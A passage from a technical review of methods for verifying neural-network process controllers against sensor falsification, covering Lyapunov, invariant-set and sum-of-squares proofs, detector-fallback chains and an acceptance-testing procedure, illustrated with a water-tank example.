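25w² − 10ew + (500/3)(w − 0.01e)(0.05e − w) = −e²/12 − (425/3)w².

The right-hand side is negative and the term added on the left is never negative, so V must decrease unless the tank is already at its target. LipSDP uses the same kind of argument, but the argument here also includes the plant.

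Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, apply quadratic constraints to whole networks controlling a linear plant. A semidefinite programme finds the multipliers and the Lyapunov function V together. Two straight lines enclose each neuron's activation function, and they fit more closely if the neuron's input stays within a limited range. The method therefore requires V to confine the plant to states where the inputs stay in range. The result is an invariant ellipsoid of states from which the plant always returns to its target.

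A narrow range makes the lines fit well but leaves room for only a small ellipsoid, while a wide range makes them fit loosely and may make the proof fail. Yin and colleagues suggest trying several ranges and keeping the one that gives the largest ellipsoid. In one example, a network with 64 hidden neurons balances a pendulum, and the proof covers no angle more than about 42 degrees from upright.

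They also prove a version for plants with unmodelled dynamics, time delays or saturating actuators, describing each with further inequalities. Both versions show that the plant returns to its target when the network receives the true state, but they don't limit the effect of a lasting false sensor reading, which moves the point the plant returns to.

Quadratic constraints can also help to design a controller. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses constraints that compare pairs of inputs, "at the expense of introducing conservatism", meaning that the method may reject safe controllers.

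### Separate limits on each slope

A lower and an upper limit on the slope can specify that the tank's gain lies between 0.01 and 0.05, which a Lipschitz bound cannot. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, set such limits on the slope of each action with respect to each reading. They then use a semidefinite programme to check whether every controller within those limits keeps the loop stable.

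The certificate covers a family of controllers, so it stays valid while a network continues to learn, provided the network's slopes stay within the limits. This is an advantage over a certificate for fixed weights, which retraining invalidates. In the simpler case of a single Lipschitz limit, the training program scales down the weights whenever the network exceeds that limit.

The plant's linear part must also be stable without the learned controller, so engineers would have to add a basic linear controller to the tank before applying the method. The guarantee limits the ratio of total output energy to total input energy, which suits disturbances that die away. If a level reading stays wrong by 20 mm, the total energy of the error grows without limit. A limit on the energy ratio also does not set a maximum water level.

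### Invariant sets under lasting falsification

Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, consider an attacker who can falsify the measurements at every step, for ever, within a fixed limit. They look for a range of readings that the loop cannot leave:

1. Assume that the readings stay within a certain range.
2. Use a network verifier to bound the actions over that range.
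3. Use the plant model to calculate the widest range of readings that these actions and the falsification can produce.
4. If the calculated range fits inside the assumed one, the proof is complete. If not, widen the assumed range and try again.

For the tank, suppose a verifier proves that the network's request stays within 0.3 litres per second of the straight line with gain 0.03, for all readings from 750 to 850 mm. Deviations from the line can then move the level by at most 0.3 × 33.3 = 10 mm, and a 20 mm falsification can move it by another 20 mm. The true level therefore stays within 30 mm of the target and the reading within 50 mm, which is the range the proof covers. These bounds hold provided the tank starts at its target.

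The network's output can jump between readings as long as it stays within 0.3 litres per second of the line. The method therefore needs no Lipschitz bound and can handle a valve that moves in steps, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. Wang and colleagues also prove that their conditions hold whenever the small-gain conditions do.

One study compared the invariant-set and small-gain methods on a simulated cart that moves to keep a pole upright, with an attacker who could alter the measured angle of the pole. With the pole allowed to lean by up to 0.7 degrees, the invariant-set method tolerated falsifications 5.3 times as large as the small-gain method did, though both limits were tiny, at about 0.074 and 0.014 degrees. The study estimated the network's Lipschitz constant by sampling, which can underestimate the constant but not overestimate it, so any error would have favoured the small-gain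 method.

The same experiment shows that even a long random test without trouble is weak evidence about what an attacker could do. A million steps of random falsification, with errors of up to 0.07 degrees, never moved the pole more than 0.073 degrees from upright. An attacker who knew the model and kept to the same limit moved it 0.44 degrees, six times as far. Wang and colleagues also found that many networks with perfect scores in training became unstable in longer simulations.

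These results date from 2019, and verifiers have improved a lot since. The method works with any verifier that can bound the network's output, so a current verifier would probably prove larger limits for the same network.

### The largest error a controller can tolerate

Engineers can also calculate how large a falsification must be before the plant can become unsafe. The tank's old on/off controller, for example, keeps the valve open only while the reading is below 850 mm. If the reading is up to E mm too low, the true level can be almost 850 + E mm while the valve is still open, and it can rise another 15 mm before the next reading. The tank can therefore overflow only if 865 + E exceeds 1,100, so an error of up to 235 mm cannot cause an overflow.

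For a network that chooses between a few fixed actions, a program can find the smallest reading error that could lead to an unsafe state. Starting from a given state, it builds a tree of possible action sequences. At each point, a network verifier finds the smallest reading error that would make the network choose each action. The program always extends the branch that needs the smallest error so far, and stops when it reaches an unsafe state. Any error smaller than that branch needs is safe from the same starting state, for as many steps as the search covered.

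The tree of possible valve sequences grows quickly. An on/off valve has about a million sequences in 20 steps, the shortest time in which the tank can overflow from its target, and about a billion billion in ten minutes, although the search may need to visit only a small fraction of them. The tank's network can request any inflow from 0 to 5 litres per second, so engineers would first have to restrict it to a few valve positions. The result would then apply to the restricted controller and might not hold for the original.

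### Sum-of-squares verification

Methods that enclose each neuron between straight lines lose some accuracy. In *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025) avoid this loss for ReLU networks by describing each neuron exactly with polynomial equations and inequalities. They then look for a Lyapunov function among polynomials and related functions. A polynomial that is a sum of squares is never negative, and a semidefinite programme can search for such sums.

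They also show how a careless local proof can approve an unstable plant. Their example follows the rule e(t+1) = 2e(t), so every deviation doubles. The tank would behave like this if the network added 0.2 litres per second for each millimetre above the target. Suppose a program checks only deviations of up to 0.5 mm and chooses the function

V(e) = (e² − 4)² / 5.

V falls at every step from within that range, so the check succeeds. But it falls because V has a local peak at the target and the plant is moving away from it. A valid proof also needs V to be lowest at the target and the plant to stay in the region where the program checked V.

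Earlier procedures dealt with this by solving a second problem afterwards. Detailleur and colleagues instead require the region itself to be an invariant set, and they enlarge it in stages without losing any part already proved. In one test, they used a network with two hidden layers of five neurons that imitated a predictive controller. The proved region was smaller overall than the set of states from which the original controller could find a permitted plan, but it included some states outside that set.

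A follow-up paper, *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025), explains that polynomials still cannot exactly describe tanh and some other smooth activation functions. An engineer must therefore accept an approximation or train the network with one of the substitutes that the team designed. The plant's equations must also be polynomials, which suits the tank, but engineers would have to approximate the equations of a reactor whose reaction rate depends exponentially on temperature.

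### Training a controller that is easy to verify

A network can also be trained so that the proof succeeds, instead of being verified only once it is finished. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train the controller and a Lyapunov function together. Earlier methods trained on individual states at which the Lyapunov condition failed. This method divides the operating region into boxes, calculates a guaranteed bound on the violation in each box, and trains the networks to reduce that bound. It splits any box that remains unproved in two and continues. The final verification can start from these boxes instead of dividing the region again.

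The largest test was a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, whose controller received only some of the measurements. Verification took 0.8 hours, compared with 8.9 for the best earlier method, and the region from which the drone provably returned to its target had 164 times the volume.

The second figure is less dramatic than it looks, because the problem has eight dimensions and a region 1.9 times as wide in every direction has about 164 times the volume. The proved region still filled only about 0.1 per cent of the box the team examined, compared with 88 per cent for a pendulum with two state variables and a strong motor. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they, like earlier researchers, have tested only systems with few dimensions. A distillation column may have dozens of state variables, while a single tank has one.

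### Following the plant step by step

Reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every state the plant can be in after one step, then uses that set to calculate the next. Li and colleagues show how alpha-beta-CROWN can do this for a network and its plant together, using a box as the set. Each box has to be slightly larger than the true set of reachable states to be sure of containing it, and the excess can build up over successive steps.

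Shorter control steps can make this worse, although they usually improve control. Suppose the tank's controller has a gain of 0.01 and the calculation for each step widens the range of possible levels by 0.1 mm. With 10-second steps, the controller's corrections keep the total widening to 2 mm. With 1-second steps, each correction is only a tenth as large, so the total widening grows to 20 mm.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) tackle the extreme case of a controller that acts continuously in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*. They divide the possible states into cells and replace the network in each cell with a straight-line approximation plus a margin for its error. The program then works out which cells the plant can move to from each cell. It can cover unlimited time by following these connections until no new cells appear. They tested the method on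 a simulated aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera images.

### What the proofs assume

Each of these proofs depends on a model of the plant. The tank's stability limit of 0.4 was calculated for a base of 2 square metres. If the base were 1 square metre, the same surplus would move the level twice as far, so the limit would be 0.2.

The proof that the level stays between 780 and 820 mm also assumes a constant demand of 2 litres per second. If customers stop drawing water and the gain is 0.01, the controller does not close the valve fully until the reading is 1,000 mm. If the reading is 20 mm too low, the true level reaches 1,020 mm. The tank doesn't overflow, but the level is far outside the proven range.

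Engineers can include a margin for such errors in the model. Wang and colleagues learned a model of the cart and pole from simulated runs and estimated its error by resampling the data. With 100 runs, the certified limits were close to those from the true linearised model. However, the error bound from resampling holds only with high probability, and it does not account for conditions missing from the data. A model learned from a plant's logs may not cover a blocked outlet if one has never occurred, and false records could distort the model.

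The falsification bound is a separate assumption, and a slow drift can exceed it.

Most of the proofs also cover only some starting states, which matters during start-up, after cleaning and whenever the network takes over from a fallback controller. The tank's on/off controller can leave the true level between about 720 and 885 mm. If the network's proof covers starting levels from 750 to 850 mm, operators should not switch back to the network as soon as the alarm clears. They should wait until the level reading is between 770 and 830 mm, because it may be wrong by 20 mm.

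### Tests on industrial processes

*Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2020) contains the clearest process-plant test of a closed-loop method, although the controller is linear, not a neural network. Ramasubramanian, Xiao and colleagues tested it on a model of the Tennessee Eastman plant, a standard chemical process for testing controllers. The controller changes over time, while a constraint limits how strongly disturbances can affect the plant's output. The tests included arbitrary adversarial disturbances and a denial-of-service attack.

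| Study | Controller | Simulated systems | Bound for lasting false readings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Lavaei | neural network | aircraft formation, power-grid frequency | no |
| Wang and colleagues | neural network | cart and pole | yes |
| Yin and colleagues | neural network | pendulum, vehicle steering | no |
| Ramasubramanian and colleagues | linear | Tennessee Eastman plant | no |
| ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues | neural network | taxiing aircraft | no, only varying camera images |
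| Shi and colleagues | neural network | pendulum, vehicle path, cart and pole, two aircraft | no |
| Detailleur and colleagues | neural network | mass on a spring, two-variable system | no |

Only one of these 14 test systems is an industrial process, and its controller is linear. Of the systems tested with neural networks, the power grid is the most like an industrial plant. Alsmeier and colleagues' simulated reactor helps fill this gap because their argument covers the network and the reactor together, but they did not include false readings.

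The methods may still suit process plants despite the shortage of tests. Many tanks and heaters have few state variables and change slowly, which makes the calculations easier than for a drone. Modelling the plant is likely to be harder. Engineers can write down a pendulum's equations almost exactly, but a reactor's behaviour changes as its catalyst ages and its pipes become fouled.

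## Combining the defences and testing the safety claim

A Lipschitz bound and a closed-loop proof both depend on an assumed falsification bound, such as 20 mm, that neither can enforce. An invariant checker can supply this bound if it raises an alarm whenever a reading is wrong by more than a certain amount. That amount is the largest error that can last undetected, so engineers can use it as the falsification bound when they analyse the network and the plant.

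### Chaining the guarantees in the tank

Suppose the tank's checker detects any falsehood above 20 mm within six steps, or one minute. The safety argument then runs as follows:

1. While the error is 20 mm or less, the closed-loop proof keeps the true level at or below 820 mm.
2. Once the error exceeds 20 mm, the checker raises an alarm within six steps.
3. The valve can raise the level by at most 15 mm per step, so those six steps add at most 90 mm, whatever the network does.
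4. The fallback controller takes over at once and stops the rise without using the suspect level reading.

The level therefore stays at or below 910 mm. The attack has used 110 mm of the 300 mm margin. More generally, the tank is safe if

E + 15 × (d + r) ≤ 300,

where E is the largest undetected error in millimetres, d is the number of steps to detection and r is the number of steps before the fallback takes effect. With E = 20 and d = 6, the fallback can take up to 12 steps, or two minutes.

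The 15 mm figure assumes that customers keep drawing 2 litres per second. If they stop, full inflow raises the level by 25 mm per step, or 150 mm over six steps. A controller with a gain of 0.01 may already have let the level reach 1,020 mm, so the tank would overflow before the alarm. With a gain of 0.05, the level stops at 860 mm, and the extra 150 mm takes it only to 1,010 mm. Engineers should therefore calculate the chain for the worst demand they expect.

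A low Lipschitz bound can also reduce the harm done before detection, but only if something limits the error in the false reading. Suppose a separate check keeps that error below 100 mm during the six steps. With a bound of 0.2, the false reading can add at most 1 litre per second, so the level rises by 30 mm instead of 90 mm. With a bound of 1, the same error can open the valve fully, and the level can still rise by 90 mm.

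### Where the 20 mm comes from

The cumulative-sum test described earlier doesn't meet the six-step requirement. With a drift of 0.6 mm per step, the alarm comes 11 minutes after the error passes 20 mm, and a slightly slower drift never triggers it.

A second level sensor on its own cable solves this. If both sensors are accurate to 5 mm, their readings should never differ by more than 10 mm. A false reading that passes this comparison is within 10 mm of the other sensor's correct reading, and so within 15 mm of the true level. Two sensors aren't enough to tell which reading is false, but the alarm works without that information as long as the fallback uses neither sensor.

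The same sensor protects against an attacker who falsifies the level and flow readings consistently. With only the mass balance check, no rule fails, so the fallback never takes over and full inflow can use up the margin in 200 seconds. A tighter Lipschitz bound does not help, because nothing limits the error in the readings. Narrowing the inlet pipe to deliver at most 2.5 litres per second extends this to 20 minutes, which helps only if somebody is watching the tank.

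If the attacker can reach both level sensors, the float switch at 1,050 mm makes the safety claim hold again, and the claim then no longer depends on the checker or the network's bound.

### A proof that covers one step

The closest published match to this chain is by Abou Halloun and Durand (2024), in *Cyberattack Detection and Handling for Neural Network-Approximated Economic Model Predictive Control*. They consider a network that imitates a predictive controller whose design keeps the plant within a safe region. At each step, a detector uses the last reading and the network's action to predict the next reading, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. They prove that the plant stays in the safe region for at least one sampling period after an undetected attack, if the controller's design tolerates a reading error of

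prediction error + alarm threshold.

Suppose the tank's last untampered reading was accurate to 1 mm and uncertainty about demand adds up to 0.5 mm of error per step. After one step, the prediction is within 1.5 mm of the true level, so a new reading that passes a 2 mm tolerance is within 3.5 mm of the true level.

The guarantee covers only one period because the calculation starts from a reading that has not been tampered with. At the next step the starting point may already be wrong by 3.5 mm, so the limit becomes 6 mm. It grows by another 2.5 mm every step and passes 20 mm after eight steps, unless an independent measurement stops the growth.

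The theorem also requires the network's action to stay within a fixed distance of the original controller's. Alsmeier and colleagues use Lipschitz constants to prove a limit of this kind, so the two results could be combined if their assumptions about the original controller match.

Abou Halloun and Durand also propose repairing an action that might be unsafe. The controller considers every state consistent with the reading and looks for an action that is safe for all of them. If the tank's reading is 1,070 mm and may be 20 mm too low, the true level could be 1,090 mm, so the repair would limit the inflow to 4 litres per second for the next step. Their reactor simulation illustrates this idea but does not test the theorem. It used an ordinary predictive controller instead of a network, and they estimated the possible states from random disturbances.

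Other work calculates all the states to which an undetected attacker could drive the plant over a longer period. Under the definition in *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023), stealthy attacks exist only if the plant can reach a critical state without triggering the detector. *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2018) encloses all the states that undetected attacks can cause in an ellipsoid and uses its volume as a measure of security. Engineers can reduce this volume by redesigning the controller and the monitor. Volume alone is a poor measure for a safety claim, because a long, thin ellipsoid can have a small volume and still extend into unsafe states.

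### What each defence does in different situations

| Situation | Invariant checker | Lipschitz bound and closed-loop proof | What else the plant needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | stays silent if the tolerance is wide enough | limit the movement of the valve and the level | nothing |
| Large falsehood in one reading | detects a jump, but may miss a slow drift | give no useful limit once the error exceeds the falsification bound | a fallback that does not use the reading |
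| Consistent falsehood in several readings | detects nothing | same as above | a sensor or switch the attacker cannot reach |
| Altered actuator command | detects it if the level or flow reading is true | do not apply, because the change comes after the network | a separate way to shut off the flow |
| Poisoned training data | rules from the design still hold, but mined rules may be wrong | still hold for the finished weights if the plant model is sound | records or a model from another source |
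| Changed plant | may raise alarms or miss the change | the network's bound holds, but the closed-loop proof may not | a new plant model and new thresholds |

An altered command is easy to detect in the tank if the level reading is accurate. If the network requests 2 litres per second and the valve delivers 5, the level rises by 15 mm although the mass balance predicts no change. Rangan, Oyama and Durand (2022), in *Actuator Cyberattack Handling Using Lyapunov-based Economic Model Predictive Control*, derive guarantees for detecting such attacks, also assuming that the controller receives accurate measurements.

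Attacks on sensors and actuators together are harder to defend against. In *Lyapunov-Based Economic Model Predictive Control*, Oyama, Messina and colleagues (2022) found that only one of the pairings of their defences worked when both kinds of attack went undetected at once. Engineers therefore cannot assume that two defences that work separately will also work together.

A proof about the finished weights gives some protection against poisoned training data, because it does not depend on how the network got those weights. If the network learned from false records to add water at 1,000 mm, the closed-loop proof should fail. But if the engineers fitted their plant model to the same records, the model may be wrong in the same way and the proof may succeed anyway.

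Plant changes can be hard to notice. If new equipment takes up a tenth of the tank's base, full inflow raises the level by 16.7 mm per step instead of 15. This difference is within a 2 mm tolerance, and there is no difference while the tank stays at its target. The level now rises 100 mm during the six steps before detection. Rangan, Oyemi and Durand (2021), in *Integrated cyberattack detection and handling for nonlinear systems with evolving process dynamics*, respond to such changes by updating the detection strategy, and keep the plant within a larger operating region for a limited time.

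### Evidence on combined use

No published study appears to have tested an invariant checker and a Lipschitz-bounded network together on one learned industrial controller. Research tends to treat the two approaches separately. For example, the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts robust training and attack detection in different categories of defence.

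*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) comes fairly close. It studies both detection and robust training for a learned controller that charges and discharges a building's battery, in a simulation based on real energy data. The strongest attacker knew the network and could alter its readings. The most harmful attack more than tripled power consumption but obviously distorted the readings. Smaller alterations still did significant harm, and the altered readings were individually statistically indistinguishable from real ones. The changes between consecutive readings did reveal the attack, which supports the use of rules like the mass balance. However, an attacker who knew about that test might avoid detection.

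They also found that the attack's effect fell by about three quarters when the same learning algorithm chose from a fixed set of actions instead of a continuous range. This complicates the case for Lipschitz bounds, because such a controller has no finite Lipschitz constant, yet it may withstand an attack better than a controller that has one.

*An RL-Based Adaptive Detection Strategy to Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) combines an attack detector with a robust controller that takes over after an alarm. Both are trained by reinforcement learning against a third program that simulates the attacker. This design broadly resembles the tank's chain, but it has no proved limit on the controller's response, and its quality depends on how good the simulated attacker is.

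### An acceptance procedure

An assessor can test the chained claim in seven steps. The order matters because each step uses the results of earlier ones.

1. State the attacker's reach. List the readings, commands and records that the attacker can alter, and say whether the attacker knows the network, the rules and the thresholds. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019), for instance, assumes someone who can influence the sensor values sent to the PLC but does not fully control the network. "Stealthy" is too vague a description. According to *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017), researchers use the word for attacks that raise no alarm, for replays of old readings and for attacks on parts of the system that no measurement reflects. If the list contains one sensor and that sensor shares a PLC with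 three others, the later steps will give a false pass.

2. List the rules and their sources. For each rule, record whether it comes from physics, a safety limit or past habits, and which readings it uses. Then cross out every rule that the attacker could satisfy by altering readings within the stated reach. A high rule count is a warning sign if most of the rules depend on the same level sensor.

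3. Measure false alarms over varied operation, including start-up, cleaning, peak demand and running on backup pumps. A quiet month proves less than it seems to. If false alarms occur at random, 30 days without one are still compatible with a rate of one every ten days, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. A checker that isn't receiving data also raises no alarms, so the assessor should break a rule deliberately now and then.

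4. Recompute the certificate on the deployed network. The assessor should read the weights back from the plant's controller, not from the vendor's files, and include the scaling, filters and rounding. The result is a false pass if the "bound" is really an estimate from sampled readings, if it has no units, or if somebody counted a verifier's "unknown" as a success.

5. Test the whole loop with an adversary who knows the defences. CISA's guidance recommends starting on infrastructure built for testing, moving on to realistic non-production systems with hardware in the loop, and only then testing in production. It allows virtual controllers where physical effects do not need modelling, but here they do.

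Testing with random noise is a common way for an unsafe controller to pass at this step. After the million random steps in the cart-and-pole experiment by Wang and colleagues, an engineer might have put the chance of a larger swing at one in a million, but a deliberately chosen false signal of the same size as the noise caused one. Testing only one kind of attacker is also misleading. The controller that acts on accumulated error exposed the attacker that Umsonst and Sandberg tried, but an attacker who somehow learned that controller's internal state exactly could do much more damage than with the simpler controller.

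To check the adversary, the assessor can run it against a controller with a known weakness. If it misses that weakness, its failure against the real controller is weak evidence of safety. The assessor should also compare the smallest falsehood that caused harm with the largest that the proof covers. If the harmful one is smaller, the proof or its plant model is wrong. If it is much larger, the safety of falsehoods between the two sizes is unknown.

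6. Rehearse the fallback, with the false reading still present, and time it from the alarm until the flow through the valve actually changes. *BALLAST* (2026) cites a review which found that most AI defences optimise accuracy or speed of classification and ignore the window in which a response must work. In the tank, that window is two minutes after the alarm. *CyFence* (2025) recommends a second controller that no attacker can reach, and allows updates only to the main one. A rehearsal that starts at 800 mm, with true readings and a forewarned operator, tests very little.

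7. Repeat the procedure after each retraining, and after changes to the plant, the rules or the thresholds. This includes retraining meant to fix a fault. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) describes flagging runs that break a safety property and adding the states they visited to the training set, which is sensible but produces a new network. An unchanged performance score is no reason to skip the tests. Replaying the old falsehoods isn't enough either, because they suited the old network, so the adversary has to search again.

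### Statistical approval and its limits

An assessor may also want to know how often a controller fails under ordinary disturbances. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical gate for learned process controllers. Operators first specify the mix of conditions they expect, such as 70 per cent normal operation and 30 per cent stress. The gate searches a simulator for the conditions in which the controller starts to fail, predicts its failure rate under the specified mix, then approves the controller, rejects it or abstains. If the gate abstains, a conventional controller runs the plant.

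They tested the gate on a simulated paper mill and the Tennessee Eastman plant. A controller counted as unsafe if it failed in more than 5 per cent of scenarios. On average, 4.4 per cent of the controllers the gate approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best competing gate. The new gate's figure rose to 7.2 per cent when real conditions differed from the specified mix by 10 per cent, and to 19.4 per cent when they differed by 30 per cent. Regular recalibration reduced the figure at 30 per cent to 9.2 per cent.

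The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. It ensures that at most 10 per cent of all submitted controllers will be both unsafe and approved. If the gate approves only a fifth of them, half of those approved could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to controllers drawn from the same population as those used for calibration, so it doesn't cover a single network that a vendor chose for its good results.

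The tests by Jang and colleagues covered noise, delays, drift and faults such as sticking valves, but not attacks. An attacker would choose the condition in which the controller performs worst, however rare that condition is in the specified mix. Passing this gate is therefore useful evidence of reliability in ordinary operation, but it cannot replace the adversarial test in step 5.
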